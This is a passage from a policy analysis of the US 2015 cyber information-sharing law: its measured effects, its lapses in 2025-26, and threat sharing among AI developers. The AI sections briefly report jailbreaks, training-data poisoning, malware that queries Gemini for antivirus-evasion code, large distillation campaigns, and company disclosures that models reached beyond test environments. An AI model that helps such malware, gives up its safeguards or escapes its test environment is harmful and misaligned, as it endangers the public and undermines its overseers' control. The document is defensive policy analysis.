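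The most favorable official assessment comes from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress. GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2025) found that policies and actions under the act had "positively contributed" to sharing between the government and others. It based this finding on the agencies' compliance with the act and on the new sharing tools. It also stated that organizations outside the federal government had no readily available way to share threat information before the act. That is hard to reconcile with the ISACs, which were already operating. According to the Congressional Research Service, DHS had also started working on what became AIS before the act, using other legal powers.

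### Sharing that nobody counts

Defenders of the law can reply that AIS is the wrong measure of its use, because the legal protections also cover warnings to an ISAC, a rival company or a private alliance. Even if the law worked perfectly, most of its effect might be in these exchanges, and AIS might carry very little.

There is good evidence that AIS is a small part of how the government and companies share threat information. GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2023) examined how 14 federal agencies exchanged threat information with the companies that run vital services. Only one used a platform for sharing indicators. Nine worked through ISACs, and all 14 gave briefings and sent written reports.

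The Intelligence Community Office of the Inspector General lists many other channels. An Energy Department program collects indicators from devices at the edges of networks. US Cyber Command, the military's cyber force, exchanges information with companies through its Under Advisement program. The FBI sends alerts to industry, and in May 2024 the Treasury started an automated feed for financial firms. Volunteers also organize on their own. In *Helping hands*, Bouwman, Le Pochat and colleagues studied a coalition of more than 4,000 members that formed to fight cyberattacks during the COVID-19 pandemic.

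The AIS figures undercount even the use of AIS, because an organization can receive AIS indicators through an ISAC or a commercial security product without connecting to the system directly. Some participants that disconnected after 2020 may have switched to one of these routes, and the table would show them as lost.

Security firms also monitor their customers' networks every day, and the Congressional Research Service warns that the market for these services might collapse without the act's explicit permission. That warning seems too strong, since companies bought such services before 2015, but the permission probably makes the contracts easier to write.

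In CNAS's *The Case for Long-Term CISA 2015 Reauthorization* (2026), Carrie Cordero and Morgan Peirce call the law a foundation of the country's cyber defense. Most of their evidence is about what companies did when the law lapsed, including bringing lawyers into more discussions before sharing information.

The defenders are right that a fall in AIS traffic does not mean that sharing fell. But they have no count of the sharing that happened elsewhere, and the law cannot be credited with all of it, since ISACs had been exchanging warnings for 16 years before Congress protected them. The other channels had not solved the problem by 2023 either, when 9 of the 21 agencies and outside organizations that GAO interviewed named limited voluntary sharing as a difficulty. One outside organization told GAO that the FBI had briefed it about five months after identifying a threat.

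### SolarWinds, Volt Typhoon and Salt Typhoon

Supporters of the law also point to famous attacks that companies and the government worked together to address. In 2020 hackers slipped malicious code into updates for Orion, a network-management program made by SolarWinds, and used it to enter government agencies and businesses. The DHS Office of Inspector General cites the response as an example of useful sharing. Shared indicators, including malware, led CISA and a military cyber unit to analyze the malicious programs and trace where they came from.

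This is evidence that sharing helped after the discovery. The inspector general does not say who supplied the malware or whether it came through AIS, and does not suggest that the supplier would have withheld it without a liability shield. The attack also went undetected for months during AIS's busiest year so far. The 12 million indicators in AIS did not help detect it, because indicators of an attack can be shared only after someone has found it.

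Volt Typhoon is a Chinese state-backed group whose break-ins to American infrastructure became public in May 2023. It mostly used legitimate tools already on its victims' computers and hid its traffic behind hijacked home and office routers. This leaves little malware to fingerprint, and blocking the addresses its traffic comes from would block ordinary people's routers. Defenders need a description of how the group behaves. The act protects sharing such a description, but a machine feed of addresses is a poor way to deliver one.

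In autumn 2024 the public learned that Salt Typhoon, another Chinese group, had broken into the networks of American telephone companies. Any argument that the act helped here would have to rest on the companies' dealings with investigators and with each other. But reporting a break-in to the FBI generally carried little legal risk even before 2015.

The joint inspectors' review covers 2023 and 2024, when both campaigns came to light, but it mentions neither. To credit the act with a success in any of the three cases, one would want a company to name a warning that its lawyers approved only because of the act. The official reviews contain no such example, which is unsurprising because companies have little reason to publish their lawyers' advice.

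### How good are shared indicators?

Even if the act caused companies to share more indicators, the benefit would depend on whether the indicators arrived in time and were new to recipients.

*Investigating the Temporal Dynamics of Cyber Threat Intelligence* (Kodituwakku, Xu and colleagues, 2024) recorded when 16 threat feeds published internet addresses and domain names connected with attacks on six critical software flaws that became public in 2023. Most of the researchers work for Centripetal Networks, a security company.

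The feeds were slowest for a flaw in MOVEit, a file-transfer program, with the first addresses appearing 30 days after the flaw's official listing. That batch contained 44 percent of the 149 addresses the feeds eventually published, and the share reached 98 percent five days later. For the other five flaws, the first indicators took between 2 and 12 days. For one of these, a flaw in Barracuda's email security product, the feeds published the first 38 percent of the indicators after 8 days and took more than three weeks to publish the rest.

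A month is a long delay when criminals are already using a flaw. The real delays may have been shorter, because a feed can list an address as suspicious before anyone connects it with a particular flaw. The sample was also only six flaws, and the researchers' contracts prevented them from naming the feeds, so it is unclear whether AIS was included.

Different feeds also have little in common. Kodituwakku and colleagues cite a 2019 comparison by Li, Dunn and others, in which the average overlap between feeds was no more than 4.5 percent. The small overlap is one of the better arguments for sharing, since it suggests that each collector sees attacks the others miss. It also means a company relying on a single feed probably misses most of what others have found.

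The largest study is *Sharing Cyber Threat Intelligence*, which collected about 6 million STIX entries from ten public sources between October 2014 and April 2023. The volume of sharing had grown steadily in recent years, but *From Text to Actionable Intelligence* (2025) summarizes the study as finding shortcomings in coverage, timeliness and data quality. *Proactively Detecting Threats* (2026), apparently drawing on the same study, reports only 2,063 unique entries a day and says about 38 percent of entries were substantially redundant, even within a single provider's output.

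AIS, by comparison, reported about 12 million indicators in 2020, or about 33,000 a day. The two counts use different methods, but the gap is another reason to doubt that all 12 million were separate and useful warnings.

### Did legal protection make a difference?

The Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS) figures don't show how much the law was used. Traffic fell by 93 percent from 2020 to 2022 and then rose more than twelvefold by 2024, while the act's protections stayed the same. A federal agency, which had never needed the liability shield, caused most of the fall. The rise began when one private platform connected. The shield may have made the decision to connect easier, but it had been available to the platform all along.

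The reasons people give for not sharing are a little more informative. Before the act, half of the practitioners in one survey blamed possible liability. In 2023 GAO listed the six difficulties that came up most often in its interviews, and fear of lawsuits was not among them. Lack of money and limits on sharing classified information came first, with 13 mentions each, followed by slow sharing with 10.

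This could mean that the law's protections worked and most companies stopped worrying, although some still feared antitrust law. It could also mean that GAO interviewed a different group, since 14 of its 21 interviewees were federal agencies.

Liability protection can remove one reason for not sharing a warning, but it does not help companies prepare one. Smaller companies told inspectors that they lacked the staff to do this, and that they could email a report but not easily convert it into the format that AIS requires.

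Congress ordered reviews of the act but never required them to determine whether companies shared anything because of it. The government also does not measure what sharing achieves. In 2023, GAO recommended that the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president, set such measures. The office refused. It said that no validated measures existed and that developing them would probably take years, according to HSToday. By December 2024 officials were working on measures for a future plan, but GAO still listed the recommendation as open.

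A better test would compare what the same companies shared with and without legal protection, while AIS, the ISACs and the attackers stayed much the same. Congress accidentally created a rough version of this test when it let the act lapse in autumn 2025.

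## What happened when the law lapsed?

The 2015 Act expired at the end of September 30, 2025, the night the federal government shut down. For the next six weeks companies could not count on its protections, and it lapsed again for a few days that winter. Officials, lawyers and industry groups had warned that sharing would fall. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that exchange threat information, has seen little change. Nobody appears to have published figures on sharing during either lapse.

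### Two lapses and three extensions

*Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (Bureaucracy Times, 2026) takes the dates of both lapses from guidance by the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency.

| Period | In force? | How the period ended |
|---|---|---|
| December 18, 2015 to September 30, 2025 | Yes | The original term ran out |
| October 1 to November 12, 2025 | No | The law that ended the shutdown revived the act |
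| November 12, 2025 to January 30, 2026 | Yes | The first extension ran out |
| January 31 to February 3, 2026 | No | A large spending law revived the act |
| February 3 to September 30, 2026 | Yes | A third extension took over without a gap |
| October 1 to December 11, 2026 | Yes | The act expires on December 11 unless Congress renews it |

Congress had time to avoid the first lapse. In May 2025, a coalition of 52 industry organizations asked for a renewal, and on September 3 the House Homeland Security Committee unanimously approved a ten-year renewal with some amendments. The full House never voted on it. Instead, on September 19 the House voted 217 to 212 for a stopgap funding bill that would have extended the act until November 21 (Friedman, 2025, *House passes continuing resolution with extension for major cyber info-sharing law*). That bill failed in the Senate, so the act and the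 government's funding expired at the same time.

The January lapse was closer to an accident of timing. The Senate passed the spending bill on January 30, the day the act ran out, but it had amended the text, so the House had to vote again. The president signed the bill on Tuesday, February 3, ending a gap that had begun on Saturday.

Congress handled the next deadline better. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reported that the Senate passed the latest stopgap on August 8, 2026, and the House passed it on September 1 by 370 votes to 48.

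### Why Congress cannot agree on a long renewal

Hardly anyone in the dispute objects to the information sharing itself. Senator Rand Paul, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the Senate Homeland Security Committee, will accept a long renewal only if it includes his free speech amendment, which would bar federal officials from pressing social media companies to restrict what people post. Such pressure "would become illegal," he said in Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026).

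Paul's complaint is about CISA (the agency), which he says tried under President Biden to influence how platforms handled posts about COVID-19 and the 2020 election. The Biden administration denied that this work infringed on free speech and said the work had ended. The 2015 Act has little to do with this. Senator Gary Peters of Michigan, the committee's senior Democrat, has accused Paul of conflating the law with the agency. But Paul's position makes sense even if he has not confused the two, because a popular law with a deadline gives him leverage that a separate speech bill would not.

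Peters has sponsored two bipartisan bills that would renew the act through September 2035, one of them with no other changes. Senior cyber officials in the Trump administration have also asked for a simple extension, so Paul is holding out against a president of his own party. He can do so because, as committee chairman, he has great influence over which bills move forward. In 2025 he canceled a committee session at which Peters expected to take up the renewal. An executive order from the White House would not solve the problem because it would not bind private plaintiffs.

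Short extensions pass despite Paul's opposition because Congress puts them in bills that fund the government. This has tied the act to budget fights unrelated to cybersecurity. Each new expiration date, including December 11, has also been a funding deadline, so a third lapse would probably coincide with another shutdown.

Supporters now hope to renew the act through the annual defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for decades. The House passed its version, with a ten-year renewal, on July 22, 2026. The Senate's version, which failed a procedural vote on July 14, has no renewal. *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* (Starks, 2026) describes a letter that 35 business groups sent to the bill's negotiators on November 1. The groups argued that AI lets attackers find and exploit flaws "at machine speed", so defenders must share warnings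 faster too. Paul has objected to earlier attempts to renew the act through the defense bill, and the renewal was still unsettled in late November. Peters is retiring, and a change in the committee's leadership could alter the outcome in 2027.

### What lawyers advised during the gap

Sharing remained legal after the lapse, and section 1510 of the act keeps the protections in effect for anything a company did before the expiration date. A bank that warned its ISAC about a fake login page on September 30 kept its liability protection, but if it had sent the warning the next morning, it would have had to rely on other laws.

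The law firm DWT (2025) counted 22 states that had passed broad privacy laws since the act took effect, with definitions of personal data that can include internet addresses. Most of these laws have exceptions for preventing or responding to security incidents, but California's exception covers only disclosures to law enforcement. Federal rules also let banks disclose personal data to guard against fraud. The second bank could therefore probably have sent most of its warning lawfully, but its lawyers would have had to check several laws first.

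DWT advised companies to consider suspending any sharing that might break a law, unless they could find an exception. For other sharing, it suggested removing or anonymizing personal details. It also told companies to review their ISAC memberships, since many sharing groups cite the 2015 Act as the basis for their work.

Another law firm, Goodwin (2025), suggested that legal and security teams rethink their tolerance for sharing sensitive indicators, "especially early-stage or borderline signals". Such a signal might be a strange login pattern that an analyst cannot yet explain. A lawyer would struggle to defend the pattern as necessary to describe a threat, but it can be more useful than a confirmed address shared after the attackers have moved on. A company that followed this advice might share almost as many indicators as before, but later, so counting them would not reveal the damage.

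### Does the protection cover the gap after all?

Peters's second bill, which he introduced during the 2025 shutdown, would have made the liability protections retroactive. Congress has not passed it, but the February 2026 extension may have had the same effect.

That extension changed the end date in section 1510. The amended text in the U.S. Code, *6 USC 1510*, gives the act one continuous effective period, from December 18, 2015 to September 30, 2026. The Code's editors record that the new date replaced the original 2025 date. *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026), a commentary from the law firm Wiley, concludes that Congress renewed the act retroactively.

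A plaintiff could answer that American courts generally presume a law does not apply retroactively unless Congress clearly says so. The agency's guidance, which lists both gaps, is also hard to reconcile with Wiley's reading. A company sued over a warning it sent in October 2025 would have a good argument but no ruling to cite.

Retroactive protection came too late to reassure anyone in October 2025. It could matter more in the next lapse, because a lawyer who has seen Congress protect sharing retroactively once may be more willing to approve it, though Congress might not do so again.

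### Predictions and observations

Most published predictions were cautious. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) wrote that sharing "may be chilled". In eSecurity Planet's *CISA 2015 Lapse Leaves US Cybersecurity Exposed*, Nathaniel Jones, a former section chief at the agency who now works for the security company Darktrace, said that a long lapse would make it harder for the industry to share indicators in real time. The Congressional Research Service warned that the government might again lack a clear view of the attacks under way, as it did before the act.

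Wiley's commentary cited the response to Salt Typhoon, the Chinese campaign against telephone companies, as an example of what the act had made possible. Its evidence is a speech on October 16, 2025, in which Brett Leatherman, who heads the FBI's cyber division, credited the companies with inviting the bureau's technical teams in to help contain the attackers. His account supports the case for cooperation, but the passage Wiley quotes does not mention the act, and the act was not in force when he spoke.

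By the time the act returned in November, officials, executives and outside experts had told Cybersecurity Dive (2025) they worried that businesses afraid of the legal risks might be sharing less information with the government, though they were not reporting a measured drop.

Some sharing clearly continued. Harris (2025) reported in *Cybersecurity Sharing Law Revived By New Federal Funding Bill* that several security companies had publicly committed to keep sharing. The Department of Homeland Security said it would preserve its sharing platform, according to Bloomberg Law's *Cyber Threat Information-Sharing Law Lapses as Shutdown Begins* (2025). But the extra legal consultations that Cordero and Peirce of CNAS described suggest that the lapse delayed some warnings even where it did not stop them.

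Daniel told Roll Call in October 2026 that he had not seen "too much change" in sharing without a long-term extension, but he thought the act's uncertain status might have discouraged organizations from starting to share or from sharing more. He also said the fight over renewal had distracted people from other cybersecurity policy.

His view is somewhat credible because he wants Congress to renew the act, and reporting a collapse in sharing would have helped his case. But he was describing a whole year, and the act was in force for roughly seven-eighths of it. The alliance's members also joined to exchange threat information, so they are among the companies least likely to stop sharing it. A hospital or water utility with one cautious lawyer might have stopped.

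### A poor experiment

The lapse is not a good test of the liability shield because much else changed at the same time. The first lapse began and ended with the longest government shutdown in American history. Federal support for the ISAC that serves state and local governments also ended on September 30, according to Particle.news' *Cyber Information-Sharing Law Expires as Federal Backing for MS‑ISAC Ends*. The funding bill that revived the act also reversed federal layoffs, as Friedman (2025) noted in *Senate continuing resolution includes CISA 2015 reauthorization, reversing reductions in force*.

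If a company sent the government fewer warnings in October 2025, its lawyers might have stopped them because the law had lapsed, or the official who usually answered its emails might have been furloughed. It is also hard to separate the law's effect from other causes during the rest of the year. Daniel noticed fewer alerts coming from the agency, but he blamed lower staffing and budgets, not the state of the law.

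Most of these disruptions would have reduced sharing with the government. If it held up anyway, that would be fairly strong evidence that existing arrangements could survive a few weeks without the shield. The disruptions could also have increased sharing between companies, since a firm that heard less from the government had more reason to ask its peers.

The six-week lapse was also too short to show much about a permanent repeal. DWT told its clients that Congress was still likely to renew the act eventually, so a company had little reason to end a sharing arrangement that worked. If Congress had repealed the act permanently, lawyers might have reopened each sharing agreement as it came up for renewal, and the effects could have taken years to appear. The February gap shows even less, since half of it fell on a weekend.

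The ISACs could find out more from their own records by comparing how long members took to pass on a warning in September and October 2025, and how many asked to postpone or leave. Exchanges between companies depend less on whether federal offices are open, so a delay in them would be easier to attribute to the lapse.

The evidence so far suggests that established sharing did not collapse within weeks of the act's expiry. It barely tests the slower effect Daniel suspects, in which organizations that might have started sharing never do.

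### What a short extension is worth

Newcomers would plausibly react more than existing members because joining takes preparation. Suppose a hospital chain considered joining an ISAC in November 2026. It would need to review the membership agreement, train staff to remove patients' details and perhaps buy new software. This could easily take longer than the few weeks of protection then left. A company that joined in 2019 has already done this work and needs only to keep going.

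According to the law firm DWT's *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026* (2026), a string of short renewals and occasional lapses has made it hard for companies to know whether they can rely on the act or make long-term plans around it. DWT advised them to look for other legal grounds for sharing. Covington, another law firm, gave similar advice after the same extension. Fein (2026) suggested that companies assess whether their current sharing should continue without the act's protections.

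This advice is sensible, but following it removes much of the benefit of a safe harbor, because a company preparing for the next lapse must work through the privacy laws that the act was supposed to let it skip. If the company concludes that it could share legally without the act, it has little need for the act. Otherwise, it may decide not to start a program that it would have to suspend every time Congress let the act lapse.

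GAO published a report on AI and cybersecurity on November 20, 2026. According to Bureaucracy Times, experts told GAO that uncertainty over liability was a key reason for reluctance to voluntarily share information about AI tools, and they wanted a long-term renewal of the act. GAO included long-term liability protection among 16 policy options but did not mention that the act would expire three weeks later.

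Fear of lawsuits was not among the main difficulties that GAO heard about in 2023, so the lapses may have revived it. But the experts GAO heard from in 2026 were discussing AI tools, and the act predates generative AI, so they might have been just as uncertain under a permanent law.

There is still a case for an expiration date as a way to make Congress review the law, but so far the deadlines have not had that effect. The first two extensions changed only the date. The Congressional Research Service notes that a shorter extension would give Congress time to see how the act works alongside newer rules, such as the 2022 law that will require operators of critical infrastructure to report serious incidents. But the rule implementing that law missed its October 2025 deadline and is still under review at the White House.

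As a compromise, Daniel has suggested renewing the act in its current form for a medium term, long enough for Congress to write an update that deals with AI. He thinks one could argue that the existing definitions already cover much of what AI companies need to share, but he would like the law to mention "distillation attacks" explicitly.

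## What do AI developers share with each other and with government today?

AI developers already exchange some threat information, much as banks and retailers did before 2015. Six companies have signed a private agreement to share it, and several let the government test their models before release. Outsiders can see very little of the information exchanged in either case.

### The Frontier Model Forum

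Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) in July 2023 as an industry nonprofit for the safety and security of frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose AI models. Amazon and Meta joined later. In March 2025 all six signed a voluntary agreement to share information with each other. The members' experts and lawyers had spent about a year settling the agreement's scope and legal protections, according to *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*.

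The agreement covers three kinds of information:

- vulnerabilities, such as a jailbreak (a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safeguards) or a way of poisoning training data
- threats, meaning attempts to get into a frontier model or manipulate it without permission, including who is behind them and any cyber threat indicators
- capabilities of concern, such as the ability to help make a biological weapon, carry out a cyberattack or act autonomously

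The last item covers much more than sharing malware signatures. A developer that finds its new model is unexpectedly good at designing toxins can warn the others that their next models may be too, even though no attack has occurred.

A criminal's use of a model to write ransomware is harder to place on the list. If he bypassed the safeguards, his method counts as a vulnerability. If the model helped him without a bypass, the developer would probably have to present the case as evidence of a dangerous capability.

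The agreement also limits what a recipient can do with the information. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses, all tied to safety and security. For example, a company can train its model to resist the jailbreaks on a rival's list, but it cannot use the list to build a better product. These limits protect the sender's secrets. They also reduce the antitrust risk, because the companies stay away from the subjects on which they compete. The Justice Department accepted the electricity industry's plan in 2000 for the same reason.

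The FMF has disclosed a little about what its members exchange. Around the time of the agreement, it alerted researchers at other member companies to jailbreaks that Anthropic had published and to OpenAI's reports on misuse. This material was already public, so the FMF was mostly making sure the right people read it. By February 2026, according to the FMF's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, members had shared security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The FMF had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for "dual-use" prompts, which are questions about biology or hacking that could come from either a scientist or an attacker. In May it reported "concrete safety and security improvements" at member companies.

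All of this comes from the FMF itself, which has given no figures and described no warning that changed what a company did. The six might exchange ten items a year or ten thousand. *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, an online forum comment, notes that the full agreement isn't public either. The FMF has a good reason to keep a collection of working jailbreaks secret, but it could publish a count without helping anyone break into a model. The official figures for Automated Indicator Sharing were unreliable, but they still showed inspectors that most participants contributed nothing.

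The FMF's membership also limits sharing. Just Security notes that the FMF does not include SpaceXAI, which makes the Grok models, or any startups or smaller developers. Nvidia, a chipmaker that also develops models, is not a member either. In February 2026 the FMF said it intended to try sharing with other frontier developers, and in May it still described this as future work.

### What companies publish about misuse

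Developers publish reports on how criminals and spies have used their models. *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026), which the FMF director gave to a House subcommittee in June, draws on several of them. The reports describe hackers linked to China, Iran, Russia and North Korea using AI agents at most stages of an attack, from scouting a network to taking its data. They also describe unskilled criminals selling ransomware that they had used a model to write.

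The testimony gives an example of information that a rival AI developer could act on. In November 2025, Google described malware that uses an AI model while the malware is running. One such program, PROMPTFLUX, requested code from Google's Gemini model to help it hide from antivirus software. Google could disable the accounts involved, but the malware's author could then switch the program to another company's model, which might take only a small change to the code.

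That other company would want the wording of the request. Software tends to repeat the same wording each time, so the company could search its records for similar requests and block the accounts that sent them. It could also test whether its own model would have supplied the code. The wording of the malware's request is more useful for these purposes than a long description of the attacker's country and motives.

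Public reports don't always include this kind of detail. When Anthropic described the Chinese spying campaign that had used its model, some security researchers complained that it had published no technical indicators. Anthropic said that it had notified the victims and the authorities, so the details may have gone to the people who most needed them. Publishing details also helps attackers, who read the reports and learn which of their methods a company has noticed.

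A company also chooses when to publish reports of misuse and which cases to include. The reports are good evidence that misuse happens, but weak evidence of how often it happens or whose models criminals prefer. A developer that reports many cases may just be looking harder for misuse than one that reports none.

### Testing a rival's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models. Each used the other's public API, with some safeguards switched off, and both published their results that August.

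Anthropic found that two of OpenAI's models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, were more willing than its own to go along with harmful requests in simulated conversations. OpenAI found that Anthropic's models refused to answer up to 70 percent of the questions on one factual accuracy test. OpenAI's reasoning models refused far less often but made more mistakes. Each company learned about weaknesses that its own tests might have missed, since developers tend to test for problems they already expect.

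The companies did this without a safe harbor, which suggests that their lawyers will allow some kinds of cooperation. But the exercise was legally easier than most sharing would be, because the models were already on sale and neither company had to reveal an unreleased product or share customer information. The results also came out weeks after the tests, which is too slow for a warning about an attack in progress.

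### Distillation

Developers have the most to gain from comparing records on adversarial distillation, the unauthorized copying of a model through its answers. Meserole told Congress that distillation transfers the original model's abilities but not its safeguards. If the copier releases the new model for anyone to download, the original developer cannot monitor or block its use.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all made disclosures about distillation in February 2026. Google described a campaign that used more than 100,000 prompts to try to make Gemini write out its full reasoning, which is better training material than an answer alone. It said companies and researchers in many countries had tried to copy its models. OpenAI told a House committee that people linked to the Chinese developer DeepSeek had reached its models through intermediaries that hid where the requests came from.

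Anthropic reported the largest numbers. It accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account. A busy programmer could have that many in a few weeks, so any one of these accounts might look like an ordinary customer's.

These figures measure attempts to copy, but it is harder to tell how much the copiers gained. In testimony quoted by Just Security, Meserole said that American models once led foreign ones by 12 to 18 months and that distillation had helped cut the lead to between 4 and 6 months. The UK's AI Security Institute found a smaller change in the gap between the hacking abilities of closed and downloadable models, which was 6 to 10 months in 2025 and 4 to 7 months in mid-2026. Neither estimate separates distillation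 from other ways a developer can catch up, such as its own research.

No single company sees a whole campaign, because a copier can spread its accounts across several developers and may use their models through cloud providers and resellers that keep their own records. CNAS has listed four kinds of clue that companies could usefully share. The hypothetical examples below show why each clue is more useful when companies combine what they know.

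| Clue | What one company might see | What a second company's records might add |
|---|---|---|
| Account details | Hundreds of new accounts under different names | The same payment card behind accounts at both companies |
| Network origins | Traffic from a proxy service that also has honest users | The same addresses arriving soon after the first company blocks them |
| Behavioral patterns | Long runs of similar coding questions at all hours | Equally long runs of mathematics questions from the same group |
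| Hashed prompts | A question that could have come from anyone | The same question, sent to both companies thousands of times |

A hash is a short code that a computer calculates from a piece of text. Two companies can compare hashes to check whether they received identical questions without showing each other what their customers wrote. Changing a single word produces a completely different hash, so a careful copier could defeat the method by having a program reword every question. The companies would probably learn more from comparing patterns of behavior.

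Some of this sharing has begun. Anthropic said in February that it was giving technical indicators to other developers, cloud providers and the authorities. A business blog post, *Frontier Model Forum*, cites an April 2026 Bloomberg report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were sharing ways to detect distillation through the FMF. However, Meserole told Congress that members had been cautious even about discussing how to identify distillation and, because of antitrust concerns, had not discussed how to counter it. These accounts could both be true if companies compare some signs of copying but decide separately how to respond.

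### The government's playbook and the missing AI-ISAC

CISA (the agency) already has a procedure for receiving information about attacks on AI systems. In January 2025 it published a voluntary playbook through its Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, a partnership with companies and foreign governments. The playbook explains how partners can report incidents and vulnerabilities in AI systems, which legal protections apply and what the agency will do with a report (CISA, 2025).

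The playbook is about cybersecurity, so a developer could use it to report that hackers had broken into the servers that hold its models. It is less clearly suited to reporting a customer who keeps asking for help with a nerve agent, because that customer may not be attacking any computer.

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an information sharing and analysis center (ISAC) devoted to AI security. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the plan assigned the work to DHS, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the Office of the National Cyber Director. On February 3, 2026, Nick Andersen, a senior official at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, described the project as an "ongoing policy dialogue" and did not know when it would be finished, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says*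 (2026). There has been no clear public sign since then that the center has opened.

It is unclear whom the center would serve. The Action Plan called for it to spread warnings across critical infrastructure, so its main users might be hospitals and power companies that run AI systems built by others. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) proposes that it connect frontier developers with national security agencies, so that each can warn the other about attempts to tamper with models. A hospital would need to know which product to patch, while a developer would need to know which foreign intelligence service was trying to poison its training data, and much of the information for developers would be classified.

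A new AI-ISAC would not bring new legal protection. DHS recently created ANCHOR-CI, a council in which officials and infrastructure companies can discuss threats. Its charter leaves out the liability protections its predecessor offered, according to Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants*. Errol Weiss, Health-ISAC's security chief, said industry leaders had counted on those protections to speak candidly about vulnerabilities. An AI-ISAC could rely on the 2015 Act for sharing that the act covers, but it would need its own arrangements for anything else.

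Meserole suggested in his testimony that policymakers improve the existing channels before building new ones, because companies already trust the channels they have. His organization, the FMF, runs one of those channels, so he has an interest in this recommendation. Still, the AI-ISAC's slow progress gives his argument some support.

### Showing models to the government

Developers also deal with the government individually. Meserole said many of them have voluntary arrangements with federal bodies, including CAISI, which tests advanced models. He cited a May 2026 Guardian report on agreements under which the Commerce Department reviews models before release. The agreements involved Google, Microsoft and xAI, so a company outside the FMF can still deal directly with officials.

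An executive order in June 2026 extended this approach by inviting developers to give national security agencies access to their most capable hacking models up to 30 days before release. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) stressed that the order gave the government no authority to approve or block a release. An official later said the arrangements were complete, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*.

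However, the government had other ways to apply pressure. It placed export controls on two Anthropic models for 18 days, and OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. A developer deciding whether to offer early access would know about both cases, so its choice might not feel entirely voluntary.

Early access lets officials see what a model can do, but it does little to warn other developers. If CAISI found that a new model could be tricked into planning a cyberattack, it would naturally tell the model's developer. The same trick might work on a competitor's model, but the published descriptions of the order don't mention any requirement that officials warn other developers.

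### The September accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, described the accord as industry self-regulation. Trump called it "morally binding", but it creates no new legal requirements.

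The accord asks each company for four layers of control, described in Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026). A company must monitor its models for dangerous abilities and for attempts to get into other systems, and an internal team must check that the monitoring works. An outside auditor assesses the controls, and a committee of independent directors receives the findings. Stan reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (2026) that the companies would hire their auditors by December 31 and had set dates in January for control standards and board reviews.

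Under this design, information goes up through a company to its own board. The published accounts mention no duty to warn a competitor or to send threat information to the government. An auditor that worked for two developers might notice the same flaw in both, but would normally owe each of them confidentiality.

The closest thing to a sharing commitment in the "Super Intelligence" safety accord is a promise to meet regularly and agree on safety standards. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) notes that the accord followed disclosures by Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI that their models had reached beyond test environments. Companies could discuss such cases at these meetings, but the accord does not require them to. Amazon and Microsoft belong to the FMF but did not sign the accord, while xAI and Nvidia signed it but do not belong to the FMF, so the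 two groups could not simply merge their work.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are also planning a standards body. OpenAI confirmed the work on September 15, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reported that the body would be modeled on FINRA, the self-regulatory organization for American brokerage firms, and might open by early 2027. It would reportedly set standards for reporting safety incidents, but its enforcement powers are undecided. The companies first wanted federal oversight but gave up on it when a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the administration.

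The government may already have made some reporting compulsory. AiSeek's *Trump Administration Imposes New AI Safety Rules* (2026), a machine-written news summary, describes an October 9 White House rule requiring AI companies to report security incidents to federal agencies immediately, with no stated penalties. This is weak evidence for such a large change. If the summary is accurate, developers must now report incidents to the government but still have no duty to tell each other.

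### What does not get through

It is hard to prove that companies are withholding information, because engineers at rival companies can share it informally. But the FMF's own statements show some gaps. When Meserole testified, its members had not discussed how to counter distillation, so they had no joint plan for blocking a copier that moved from one company to the next. In May 2026 the group was still exploring how to share information with governments. Individual members could brief officials about their own models, but the FMF had not announced a working channel for passing on what its six members had learned together.

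In its May brief, the FMF warned that companies will share less if taking part in a sharing forum can trigger a duty to report to a regulator. It wants voluntary sharing for early warnings and near misses, and formal reporting only for serious incidents. This division is reasonable, but it also suits the companies, which would decide for themselves what to share about anything less serious.

People who work in the field do not think the present channels are enough. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) consulted more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society for *AI Security Priorities*. They ranked better sharing of information and incidents as the second most important priority for AI security, after a national strategy to deter theft and sabotage. Some of the researchers work for companies that sell AI security services, though a sharing system would benefit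 those companies less than several of the paper's other proposals would.

Smaller developers benefit least from current sharing. Suppose Anthropic and Google both block a group of accounts that has been copying their models, and the group moves on to a startup. Anthropic and Google can warn each other through the FMF, but the startup has no access to that channel. Unless either company contacts the startup or publishes the details, the startup will have to discover the group for itself.

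## Is antitrust law what keeps AI developers from sharing?

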